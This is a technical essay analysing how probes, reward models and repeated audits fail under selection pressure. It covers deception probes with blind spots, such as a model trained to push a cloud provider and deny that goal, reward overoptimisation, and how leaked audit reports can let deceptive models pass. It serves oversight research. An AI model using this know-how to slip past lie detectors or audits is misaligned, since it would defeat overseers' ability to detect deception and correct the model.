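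Hollinsworth and colleagues built an example of a lasting blind spot by training a model to steer some users towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having that goal. When the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. A clean reading was therefore about 16 times more likely from an honest denial than from a false one, which is 4 bits of evidence. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged 2% of its denials of the same goal. This was the same rate as for honest denials, so a clean reading provided no evidence. The researchers suggest that the persona active for free users may, in a sense, "believe" that it has no hidden goal. More prompts from free users would measure the flag rate more precisely but would still provide no evidence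 about the goal.

A high overall score can hide such a gap. A lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it flagged only 2% of the lies the model told without being instructed to. The instructed lies, which were easy to detect, dominated the average. The spontaneous lies were subtle, so the detector may not have been broken, but a dangerous model's lies might be subtle too.

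Some probes fail because they track something that merely accompanied truth in their training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model simple questions and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared correct answers without the brackets to wrong answers with them. Nearly all the earlier probes did worse than chance, rating the wrong answers as more truthful. Most of the same probes had scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the model played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, separated the correct and wrong answers perfectly, though the researchers expect that other such confusions remain.

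The error can come from how the developer built the probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variance in its performance. A developer who ranks every candidate with one probe relies on the same training instructions, with the same blind spots, for all of them.

Selection then favours bad models that fall into the probe's blind spots. In the earlier example of 90 bad models, if all the ordinary noise comes from the prompts, the chance that the winner scores at least as well as an average good model is 11%. If one bad model in 50 has a form of deception that the probe misses, so that it scores like a good model on average, the chance rises to 64%. Using more prompts reduces the noise but makes selection more likely to pick a blind-spot model. With unlimited prompts, the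 11% would fall to zero, but the 64% would rise to 84%, because a blind-spot model would win whenever the batch contained one.

If truly good models replaced those blind-spot models in the same proportion, the distribution of scores and the number of selection bits would stay the same, but the developer would release a good model instead of a deceptive one. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs information beyond the ranking, such as the probe's results on models known to be deceptive in many ways, or a second probe that does not share the blind spot.

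## Optimising against a learned reward model

In the last example, the auditor could not tell from the ranking alone whether the winner was good or deceptive. Researchers studying reward models have had this information, because they built experiments in which a second, trusted score stands in for the truth. A reward model is a network, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, that scores a language model's answers. Developers then push the language model towards answers that score highly. The score is an imperfect measure of what people want, as a probe score is of honesty, so developers need to know how hard they can push before the answers stop improving.

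Selection here acts on a language model's answers, whereas in the earlier cases it acted on whole models. The amount of selection is the KL divergence between the model's distribution of answers after optimisation and its distribution before. Papers in this literature use natural logarithms, so the figures below are in nats unless marked as bits.

### True reward rises, then falls

Collecting human judgements for every level of optimisation would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each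 proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

They tried two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n selection keeps the draft with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to raise that score. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten drafts, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by the same measure was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a good gold score again. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts changed smoothly, with the gold score rising at first and later falling while the proxy score kept rising.

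With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the second, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

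Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then the true reward rises on average half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

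Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further. The size of the language model being optimised hardly mattered. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the limit on optimisation depends mostly on the proxy.

Training on more comparisons also improved the proxy, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. Proxies of every size did barely better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much new data helped a lot.

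*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so the problem does not require a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, models with a large KL budget did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since worked out the largest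 gain any method could achieve with a given divergence. Best-of-n came close to it in their tests, while three common training algorithms fell well short. This fits Gao and colleagues' result, since it means that much of the divergence in ordinary training comes from changes that do not raise the reward.

### A budget set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give the scaling law for data that was missing in 2022. They model a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better, and chose the pairs without knowing the rewards.

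A base policy picks among the relevant answers without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. An informed policy can use the comparisons, but its choices may diverge from those of the base policy by at most K nats on average. Its gain Δ over the base policy then satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first reuses the inequality behind Russo and Zou's bound on a winning probe score. Under the base policy, the choice of answer is independent of the rewards, so for any positive number t,

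$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Minimising the right-hand side over t gives σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already shown that this kind of bound holds whenever the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

For the second half, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one earns μ on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average value of Z, the amount by which the best relevant answer in the dataset beats μ, or zero if none does. On average, at most 2pM answers in the dataset are relevant. Adding up their contributions gives

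$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right]\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best t again gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The number of answers a dataset covers limits how much useful selection it can support. Picking the best of N answers takes about ln N nats, so the limit grows with the logarithm of that number. The labels don't affect the limit, which would hold even if the developer knew the exact true reward of every answer in the dataset. A set of 300,000 comparisons can hold up to 300,000 bits about the rewards, but it supports only about 19 bits of useful selection, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt.

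As a result, the ceiling on the gain rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Each doubling of the data allows about one more bit of selection.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that earns at least about 1/√2 of the ceiling when K and M are large. The developer takes about √(2M) answers, or 774 for M = 300,000, and compares every pair to rank them all. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and picks the highest-ranked. The procedure also works with noisy labels, as long as the better answer tends to win, because each answer takes part in hundreds of comparisons and the errors average out.

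The developer should therefore let K grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one brings no further gain. In the theory, the excess does no harm if the proxy is ideal, meaning that it equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. A trained network is not ideal, so extra selection can make the answers worse, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

### What the experiments tested

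Aouad and colleagues tested the law in a larger version of the 2022 design. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten copies of each proxy on datasets of 600 or more comparisons. They applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

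A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak for all three sizes of proxy. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Replacing best-of-N with a smoother rule of the kind Aminian and colleagues studied barely changed the result. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, the √(ln M) line still explained about 95% or 96% of the variation.

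There is very good evidence that returns to data diminish about this fast, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A linear function of ln M, without the square root, fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range of datasets. The law held even though the gold rewards were somewhat skewed rather than normal.

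The experiments provide less evidence about where selection should stop. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers takes only 8.0 nats, and ln M for the largest dataset is 12.6. If the gain depended only on the smaller of K and ln M, it would have stopped growing at about 3,000 comparisons, where ln M passes 8, but it kept growing up to 300,000. One explanation is that the useful budget was well below ln M, as it would be with a small p. Another is that more data made the proxies more accurate at every level of selection, which the bound does not describe.

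The theory also doesn't fully match the test. None of the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, and the answers to them were new. If the theory is taken literally, the comparisons covered none of these answers and should have been useless. The proxies did well because they generalised from similar answers, and the theory represents all of this generalisation with the single number p.

### What a probe's examples would support

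Suppose a developer fits a probe on 1,500 labelled examples and uses it to select models. A labelled example covers one item, whereas a comparison covers two, so the corresponding limit with p = 1 is log2(1 + 1,500), or between 10 and 11 bits. Choosing the best of about 4,000 models would reach that limit. Ten times as many examples would raise it by only 3.3 bits.

This is an analogy. Aouad and colleagues studied answers to prompts, which differ from audits in several ways that could make the figure for an audit much smaller or larger.

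The most serious problem is that all 1,500 examples may come from one model. In the reward experiments, the comparisons and the candidates were both answers from the same language model. In an audit, the candidates are whole models, so a strict count would include only models whose status is known. If the developer has checked the probe on 20 such models, the limit falls to log2(21), or 4.4 bits, which is about the pressure from choosing the best of 56 candidates. The limit based on 1,500 examples would be reasonable only if deception looks much the same inside every candidate, so that examples from one model help the probe detect it in the others.

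The number of training examples may also understate how much information a probe has about a property. The language model may already represent the property clearly in the activations the probe reads, so the probe can need very little data. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear probe for grading answers to science questions reached an accuracy score of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on 50 questions. Twenty times as many questions raised it only to 0.83. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to be of any use. Some kinds of learner seem to gain far more from each example than others, so the number of examples alone is a poor guide to how much selection a probe or reward model can bear.

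The law also describes a true reward with no upper limit, while the property an audit checks is usually yes/no. If one model in ten is good, selecting a good one with a perfect audit takes 3.3 bits, and further selection cannot improve the result. A ten-bit budget would be needed only if good models were as rare as one in a thousand.

Even where the budget applies, it limits only how much selection can improve the winner, not how much selection weakens the evidence about it. If a probe separates good and bad models by 3σ, the best of 90 to 445 bad models can pass as good, however many examples were used to fit the probe. After 5.1 to 7.4 bits of selection, a high score on such a probe would no longer be evidence that the winner is good, even though the budget is 10 or 11 bits.

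Finally, any budget in bits assumes that extreme errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a proxy's errors have heavy tails, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the base model, and they need not be any better than it. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.87. A policy that makes errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.22 bits. If it instead makes errors above a million happen once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.0004 bits. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, that gain would take over 200 bits.

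Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a real reward model scored very highly, to see whether such extremes could be reached with little optimisation. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats, for a gain of only about 0.02. The danger is also smaller for a developer who releases a single model, since an extreme that turns up once in 100,000 runs will probably never appear. The danger would be greater for a system that produces millions of answers.

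### An optimiser with no limit

The results so far assume that the developer can stop optimising. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information an objective would need to contain to be safe when an agent pursues it as far as the world allows. In their setup, the designer specifies a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works, and therefore which outcomes it can bring about, and chooses the one that maximises the proxy.

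Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two values. The "contemporary" value is that of the best uninformed behaviour, and the "primordial" value is that of pursuing the best uninformed goal. A robot controlled by a random network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that competently pursues a random goal might rearrange the world in ways that leave nothing people value. They place the safety threshold somewhere between the two values. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces the contemporary value with the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent.

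Their main theorem is a lower bound on the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D(v\,\|\,b)$$

Here p_att is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The threshold is v, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D(v‖b) is the KL divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are v and b, respectively.

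A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability b, independently of the others, and the outcomes fall at random into L groups. The environment makes exactly one group attainable, so p_att is 1/L. The designer does not know which group, but the agent finds out and takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group.

If the proxy contained no information about safety, the agent's favourite outcome in each group would be safe with probability b. Raising that probability to v in one group takes at least D(v‖b) bits of information about which of its outcomes are safe. Because KL divergence is convex, reaching an average probability of v across the groups takes the least information when every group has the same probability. The groups are independent, so information about one doesn't help with another, and the total is at least L × D(v‖b)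 bits.

To put a number on this, let the threshold be 0.5 and the baseline 0.01, and suppose that no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Then

$$D=0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33\text{ bits}$$

and the objective must hold at least 2.3 million bits about what people want. Making safe outcomes much rarer changes the answer far less than making each outcome harder to attain:

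| Highest chance that any one outcome is attainable | Bits needed, baseline 0.01 | Bits needed, baseline one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 | 9,000 |
| One in a million | 2.3 million | 9.0 million |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion | 9.0 trillion |

A yes/no label holds at most one bit, so the labels in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset could supply at most about an eighth of 2.3 million bits. A probe whose only information about deception came from 1,500 yes/no labels could cover at most about 640 groups in the toy case. Both theories are therefore about coverage. One requires the data to include the answers the policy might choose, and the other requires the objective to include a safe choice for each situation the agent might face.

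Such amounts may be within reach, though Marklund and colleagues suggest otherwise. The 2.3 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short book, and a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about human preferences from its training text. The theorem requires only enough information to pick out a safe outcome, which is under seven bits if one outcome in a hundred is safe. Marklund and colleagues argue that real cases are far worse. For an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, they say, describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones prove unattainable. But since the theorem doesn't require full descriptions, terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

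### When one judgement covers many outcomes

The theorem also assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a nearly identical one. People do not have to learn their preferences one outcome at a time, and the results on new prompts showed that reward models do not either. If the designer can rule out whole classes of outcomes at once, the requirement could be much smaller.

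Marklund and colleagues partly answer this by assuming that outcomes fall into known cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards between cells. The same bound then holds, with the attainability of a cell replacing that of a single outcome. If the most attainable cell can be reached one time in a thousand, the example above needs only 2,300 bits.

They doubt that this helps much in practice. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a cell is hardly more attainable than any one of its members. The bound depends heavily on this assumption. If a cell instead contained 5 million outcomes, each independently attainable one time in a million, at least one would be attainable over 99% of the time, and the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. Real environments must lie somewhere between these extremes. An agent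 that cannot carry out one plan can often carry out a slightly different one with much the same result, which is a reason to expect a smaller requirement than the original theorem gives.

The designer in the theorem also fixes the objective before the agent learns anything about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent works, so that people can judge the situations that arise instead of all those that might. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of a similar approach. Under their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new reward model trained for each, raises the final true reward by βd ln k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds, which nobody had tested.

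### A weak proxy can still help

An objective that is unsafe to maximise may be useful if optimised only a little. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information about the true reward that, optimised to some level, leads the agent to do better than the best uninformed behaviour. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

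The proof uses a proxy equal to a tiny multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. The agent starts from an even mix of the best uninformed policies and shifts slightly towards those with a higher proxy reward. The noise is as likely to push towards a bad policy as a good one, so it cancels on average and leaves the small true component. The value therefore rises at first, at a rate proportional to how much the policies differ in true value. The improvement may be minute, and the proof does not establish its size or where it ends. The theorem also shows only that some proxy works, so a developer's own proxy may not.

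A result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a condition for whether the first bit of optimisation helps. They study a policy that maximises a proxy reward r̂ minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model, so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. The change in true reward is exactly

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{\hat r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\hat r/\lambda}\right]}\right)$$

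where the covariance and the average are over the base model's answers. When λ is large, this is close to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards divided by λ. Light optimisation therefore helps if the proxy tends to be higher on better answers, and hurts if it tends to be higher on worse ones.

As λ shrinks, the exponential gives more of the weight to the few answers with the highest proxy scores, and the covariance over ordinary answers matters less. A proxy can agree with the true reward on almost every answer and still be wrong about those few. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with a handful of possible outputs, where the effect of every level of selection can be calculated exactly. With one proxy, best-of-n selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as selection settles on a single bad output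 that the proxy ranks highest. With another proxy, the true reward falls from the start.

An auditor could check for the second kind of failure by testing a probe on ordinary models whose status is known and seeing whether the good ones tend to score better. The first kind is much harder to rule out this way, because a sample of 100 ordinary models would probably contain none of the one-in-a-thousand cases that ten bits of selection would find.

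## Repairing a model after each audit report

A developer will seldom throw away an expensive model because of one bad report, since it is usually cheaper to fix the fault and run the audit again, as in Anthropic's loop of auditing, rewinding and retraining. If the next result is clean, the repair may have removed the unwanted property, or the team may have learned enough about the audit to get past it without meaning to.

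The textbook advice for statisticians with this problem is to collect fresh data each time. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that fresh data is often too expensive, and that splitting one dataset among m analyses leaves each with about 1/m of it. In practice, people reuse their test data, and an auditor with a limited supply of good test prompts will want to do the same.

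### Counting the possible reports

The earlier argument about reusing a secret sample of test prompts applies here. Each possible transcript, meaning the full record of reports so far, leads to one particular next model. If any bad model chosen without knowledge of the sample passes with probability at most d, and there are N possible transcripts, then the chance of a false pass is at most N × d.

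If the reports contain b bits, N is at most 2^b and the bound is 2^b × d. The same bound applies to a team that makes some choices at random, because the bound holds for every possible outcome of those choices.

With d at 1%, the bound reaches 100% after 6.6 bits, and the guarantee is gone.

Adding prompts can restore the guarantee. Suppose each prompt independently has a 5% chance of exposing any given bad model. A bad model then passes a 90-prompt audit with probability 0.95^90, or about 1%. Another 13.5 prompts halve that probability, which offsets one more leaked bit.

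The weak point is the assumption that d applies to every bad model. If some bad model passes on every possible sample, as one in a probe's blind spot would, then d is 1 and the audit gave no guarantee to begin with. The bound covers only what the team learns about the hidden part of the audit.

### How much each kind of report leaks

The least informative report is a bare "fail". A team that hears only "fail" until its first pass learns only the round in which the pass comes. Over T rounds there are T possibilities, so the leak is log2(T) bits. The team could decide in advance which model to submit after each failure. Its chance of a false pass within T rounds is therefore at most T × d, the same bound as if it had chosen T models beforehand and discarded those that failed.

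The earlier calculation counted a full bit for every pass/fail report. That count is right if the developer keeps changing the model after a pass, because the verdicts can then come in any order.

The table uses the 5% assumption from above. The third column gives the bound for an audit with 90 prompts.

| Reports the team has seen | Largest possible leak, in bits | Bound on a false pass | Prompts needed to keep the bound at 1% |
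|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 90 |
| "Fail" until the first pass, within 10 rounds | 3.3 | 10% | 135 |
| One score between 0 and 1, to two decimal places | 6.7 | about 100% | 180 |
| Ten pass/fail verdicts in any order | 10 | no guarantee | 225 |
| One feature out of 12,288 | 13.6 | no guarantee | 274 |
| A list of 100 features out of a million | 1,468 | no guarantee | about 19,900 |

A report that names one feature out of 12,288 leaks up to 13.6 bits, about twice what a 1% false-pass rate can offset. To give the same guarantee after one repair as an audit that reports only "fail" and has a 1% false-pass rate, an audit that names the feature would need a false-pass rate of one in 1.2 million. A more detailed report therefore strengthens the guarantee only if the audit's false-pass rate falls by more than enough to offset the leak.

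The report may leak far fewer bits than it contains. If this model would have produced the same feature name under any sample of prompts, the team learns nothing about the sample from the name. If eight names were possible, the leak is at most 3 bits. But if the team is also unsure which methods the auditor uses, that choice is part of what is hidden, and the team could learn a good deal about it from a feature name.

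A detailed report also helps the team make a better repair, and the bound doesn't account for this. Suppose a repair after a bare "fail" produces a good model 10% of the time, good models pass 90% of the time, and bad ones pass 1% of the time. A model that passes is then 91% likely to be good. If naming the feature raises the success rate of repairs to 50%, the false-pass rate could rise from 1% to 9% before a passing model became less than 91% likely to be good. The detailed report would therefore be worth having if it raised the false-pass rate fivefold, but not if it raised it twentyfold. We can't use the bound to predict which of these to expect.

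A long record of audit results can leak few bits if one kind of result is rare. Dwork and colleagues used this fact in SparseValidate, a 2015 procedure that stops answering once a set number of checks have failed. Suppose a team audits 100 checkpoints of a model during training, and at most three raise an alarm. There are 166,751 possible records of which checkpoints raised one, so the record leaks at most about 17.3 bits, compared with up to 100 if any number of checkpoints could raise an alarm.

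Mutual information is not a safe substitute for these counts. According to Dwork and colleagues, k bits of mutual information can raise the chance of a bad event from d to as much as k/(2 log2(1/d)). If an audit's false-pass rate is one in a million, one bit of mutual information could raise it to 2.5%, while a report with only two possible values could raise it to at most two in a million.

### What a few leaked bits can unlock

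In simple cases, though not in all, observing one more bit lets someone steer an outcome by at most one more bit. Suppose a light turns on if a player's choice matches a hidden coin flip. A player who can't see the coin has no influence over how often the light turns on. Seeing it gives the player complete control, so one observed bit adds one bit of control.

Suppose a channel transmits a million-bit message only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who guesses the password succeeds about once in 2^50 attempts, and so transmits about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. Seeing the 50 bits of the password first raises that average to the full million.

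This is consistent with the 2^b bound, which limits the chance of getting through, not the amount that gets through. Knowing the password multiplies that chance by at most 2^50, because someone without it could guess it. The same reasoning gives a second proof of the bound. A team with no reports could guess the transcript and act on it, and the guess would be right with probability at least 1/2^b. Its chance of a false pass is therefore at least 1/2^b of what it would be with the real reports. Without reports the chance is at most d, so with them it is at most 2^b × d.

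An audit can resemble the locked channel. Suppose a labelling error makes the auditor skip one of 12,288 features at random. A bad model whose deception involves a single feature has a one in 12,288 chance of using the unchecked one. If a report reveals which feature was skipped, a team or an automated repair process can make a false pass certain. The leak is only 13.6 bits, but the model can now use that feature for deception of any kind and complexity. The number of bits leaked doesn't indicate how harmful a model that falsely passes might be.

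### Coarser answers

Even reports that seem too vague to matter can add up. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which entrants submit predicted labels for a test set and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many lists of random labels, keeps the ones that score slightly better than chance, and takes a majority vote for each label. The vote combines the lists' small advantages. After k submissions on n hidden labels, the attacker's score beats chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing about the task. A team that makes many small changes to a model and keeps all those that slightly improve its audit score is in effect doing the same.

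The team need not intend any harm. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who has 10,000 variables and labels assigned by coin flip. The analyst keeps only variables that correlate with the labels in both the training data and the holdout set, and builds a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier scores over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy is 50%. The score is too high because the analyst used the holdout set both to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

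Their remedy, Thresholdout, is the one-bit confirmation described earlier, plus a rule for results that the holdout data do not confirm. If the training and holdout figures differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst gets the holdout figure with noise added, and this uses up part of a limited budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting. In a second version, where 20 variables did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

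Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. The proof that this works counts transcripts. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is η, the released score can improve only about 1/η times. To reconstruct everything an entrant has seen over t rounds, we need only know when those improvements came and what the new scores were, which takes at most

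$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\log_2\frac{4t}{\eta}\ \text{bits}$$

For a margin of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, this comes to 183 bits. Releasing every score to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, could leak about 16,600 bits.

If an audit's score is an average over n hidden prompts, we can calculate how many extra prompts are needed to offset these leaks. For a model chosen in advance, the average is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n), so when ε is 0.1, each leaked bit requires about 35 more prompts. Suppose we want to be 99% sure that the average is off by no more than 0.1 for all 1,000 models. Counting transcripts, we need about 6,600 prompts with the Ladder and 576,000 with full scores. The Ladder's margin can add another 0.1 to the error. If the 1,000 models were chosen in advance, 610 prompts would be enough.

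Withholding small changes in score seems to do honest entrants little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed. It may harm an audit team more, because a repair that makes a model slightly less deceptive would look the same as one that does nothing. The Ladder also gives a reliable score only for the best model so far, which is enough for choosing a model to release but less useful for diagnosing a fault.

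The Ladder protects less well against several teams that pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts that receive feedback. All the teams working on a model at a company should therefore share one Ladder.

Halving the Ladder's error takes about eight times as much data. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to between five and six times by adding random noise to each comparison and each released score. For models chosen in advance, four times as much data is enough. Hardt also demonstrated an attack that badly biases the original Ladder but not the noisy version.

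A team can also repair less often. In a method from Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper, the amount of data needed grows with the number of times the analyst changes course, but only logarithmically with the number of questions. Auditing twenty variants together and then making one set of repairs should therefore do much less damage than making twenty repairs in a row.

### Sealed panels and fresh prompts

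*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tests several of these remedies side by side. It studies an AI agent that earns a reward whenever its predictions improve on a fixed set of test items. The agent cannot see or change the items and learns only the released scores. The audit tests predictions rather than a model's internals, but the structure is the same as in a repair loop.

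In their central result, the reward at each step is the old loss minus the new one, so the rewards add up to the first loss minus the last, which is the overall improvement. When loss is measured on a finite panel of items, this total can overstate the real improvement by at most twice the panel's largest error on any model the agent could reach, no matter how many steps the agent takes.

How wrong the panel can be depends on which models the agent could reach. If the reports leak b bits, the final model is one of at most 2^b candidates, and the panel's largest error on them grows roughly as √(b/n). This limit is useless if the process can memorise the panel. Training directly against a probe comes closer to memorising it, because a gradient leaks far more information than a score does.

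The cancellation also requires counting setbacks. If an agent is rewarded for each improvement but not penalized for each decline, it can accumulate reward forever by alternating between a better state and a worse one. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, rewards of this kind added up to 1.42 while the agent's real performance fell by 0.07. Similarly, a repair team that counts the faults it has fixed, but not the ones its repairs bring back, could report steady progress while the model gets no better.

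They then let an attacker submit 8,000 adaptive queries against a panel of 200 items. When the attacker saw every score exactly, its apparent progress exceeded its progress on fresh items by 3.24, above the theoretical limit of 1.64. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the gap to 1.37. The gap was zero with the Ladder, rounded scores, or a single score released at the end.

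The fresh subsample counts as a successful defence because 1.37 is below the limit, but it left more than 40% of the original gap. The zeros show that the attacker could gain nothing from coarse scores, but they don't show that an honest team could still use those scores to make repairs. A bigger panel also worked. The attack exceeded the limit in every run with 800 items or fewer and in none with 3,200 or more.

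Entirely new prompts, drawn after the last repair, are the cleanest remedy when the auditor can get them. What the team learned about the old prompts no longer helps it, so d applies again as if there had been no reports. But the reports may also have revealed which features the auditor examines or which kind of scenario set off the alarm, and that knowledge still helps the team if the new prompts are of the same kind and read with the same tools. The auditor would also have to change the method. Mittal and Gupta warn that even a perfectly sealed audit may not cover everything a developer cares about.

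### Why reused benchmarks have held up

These bounds suggest that machine learning's standard test sets should have become useless years ago, because researchers have reused them thousands of times while copying each other's best ideas. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that in the worst case a test set can lose its value once the number of models tested exceeds the number of test examples, which has long been true of popular datasets.

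Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether repeated tuning on the same test images had caused overfitting. They built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If repeated tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning, but newer models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the era of deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The models also stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

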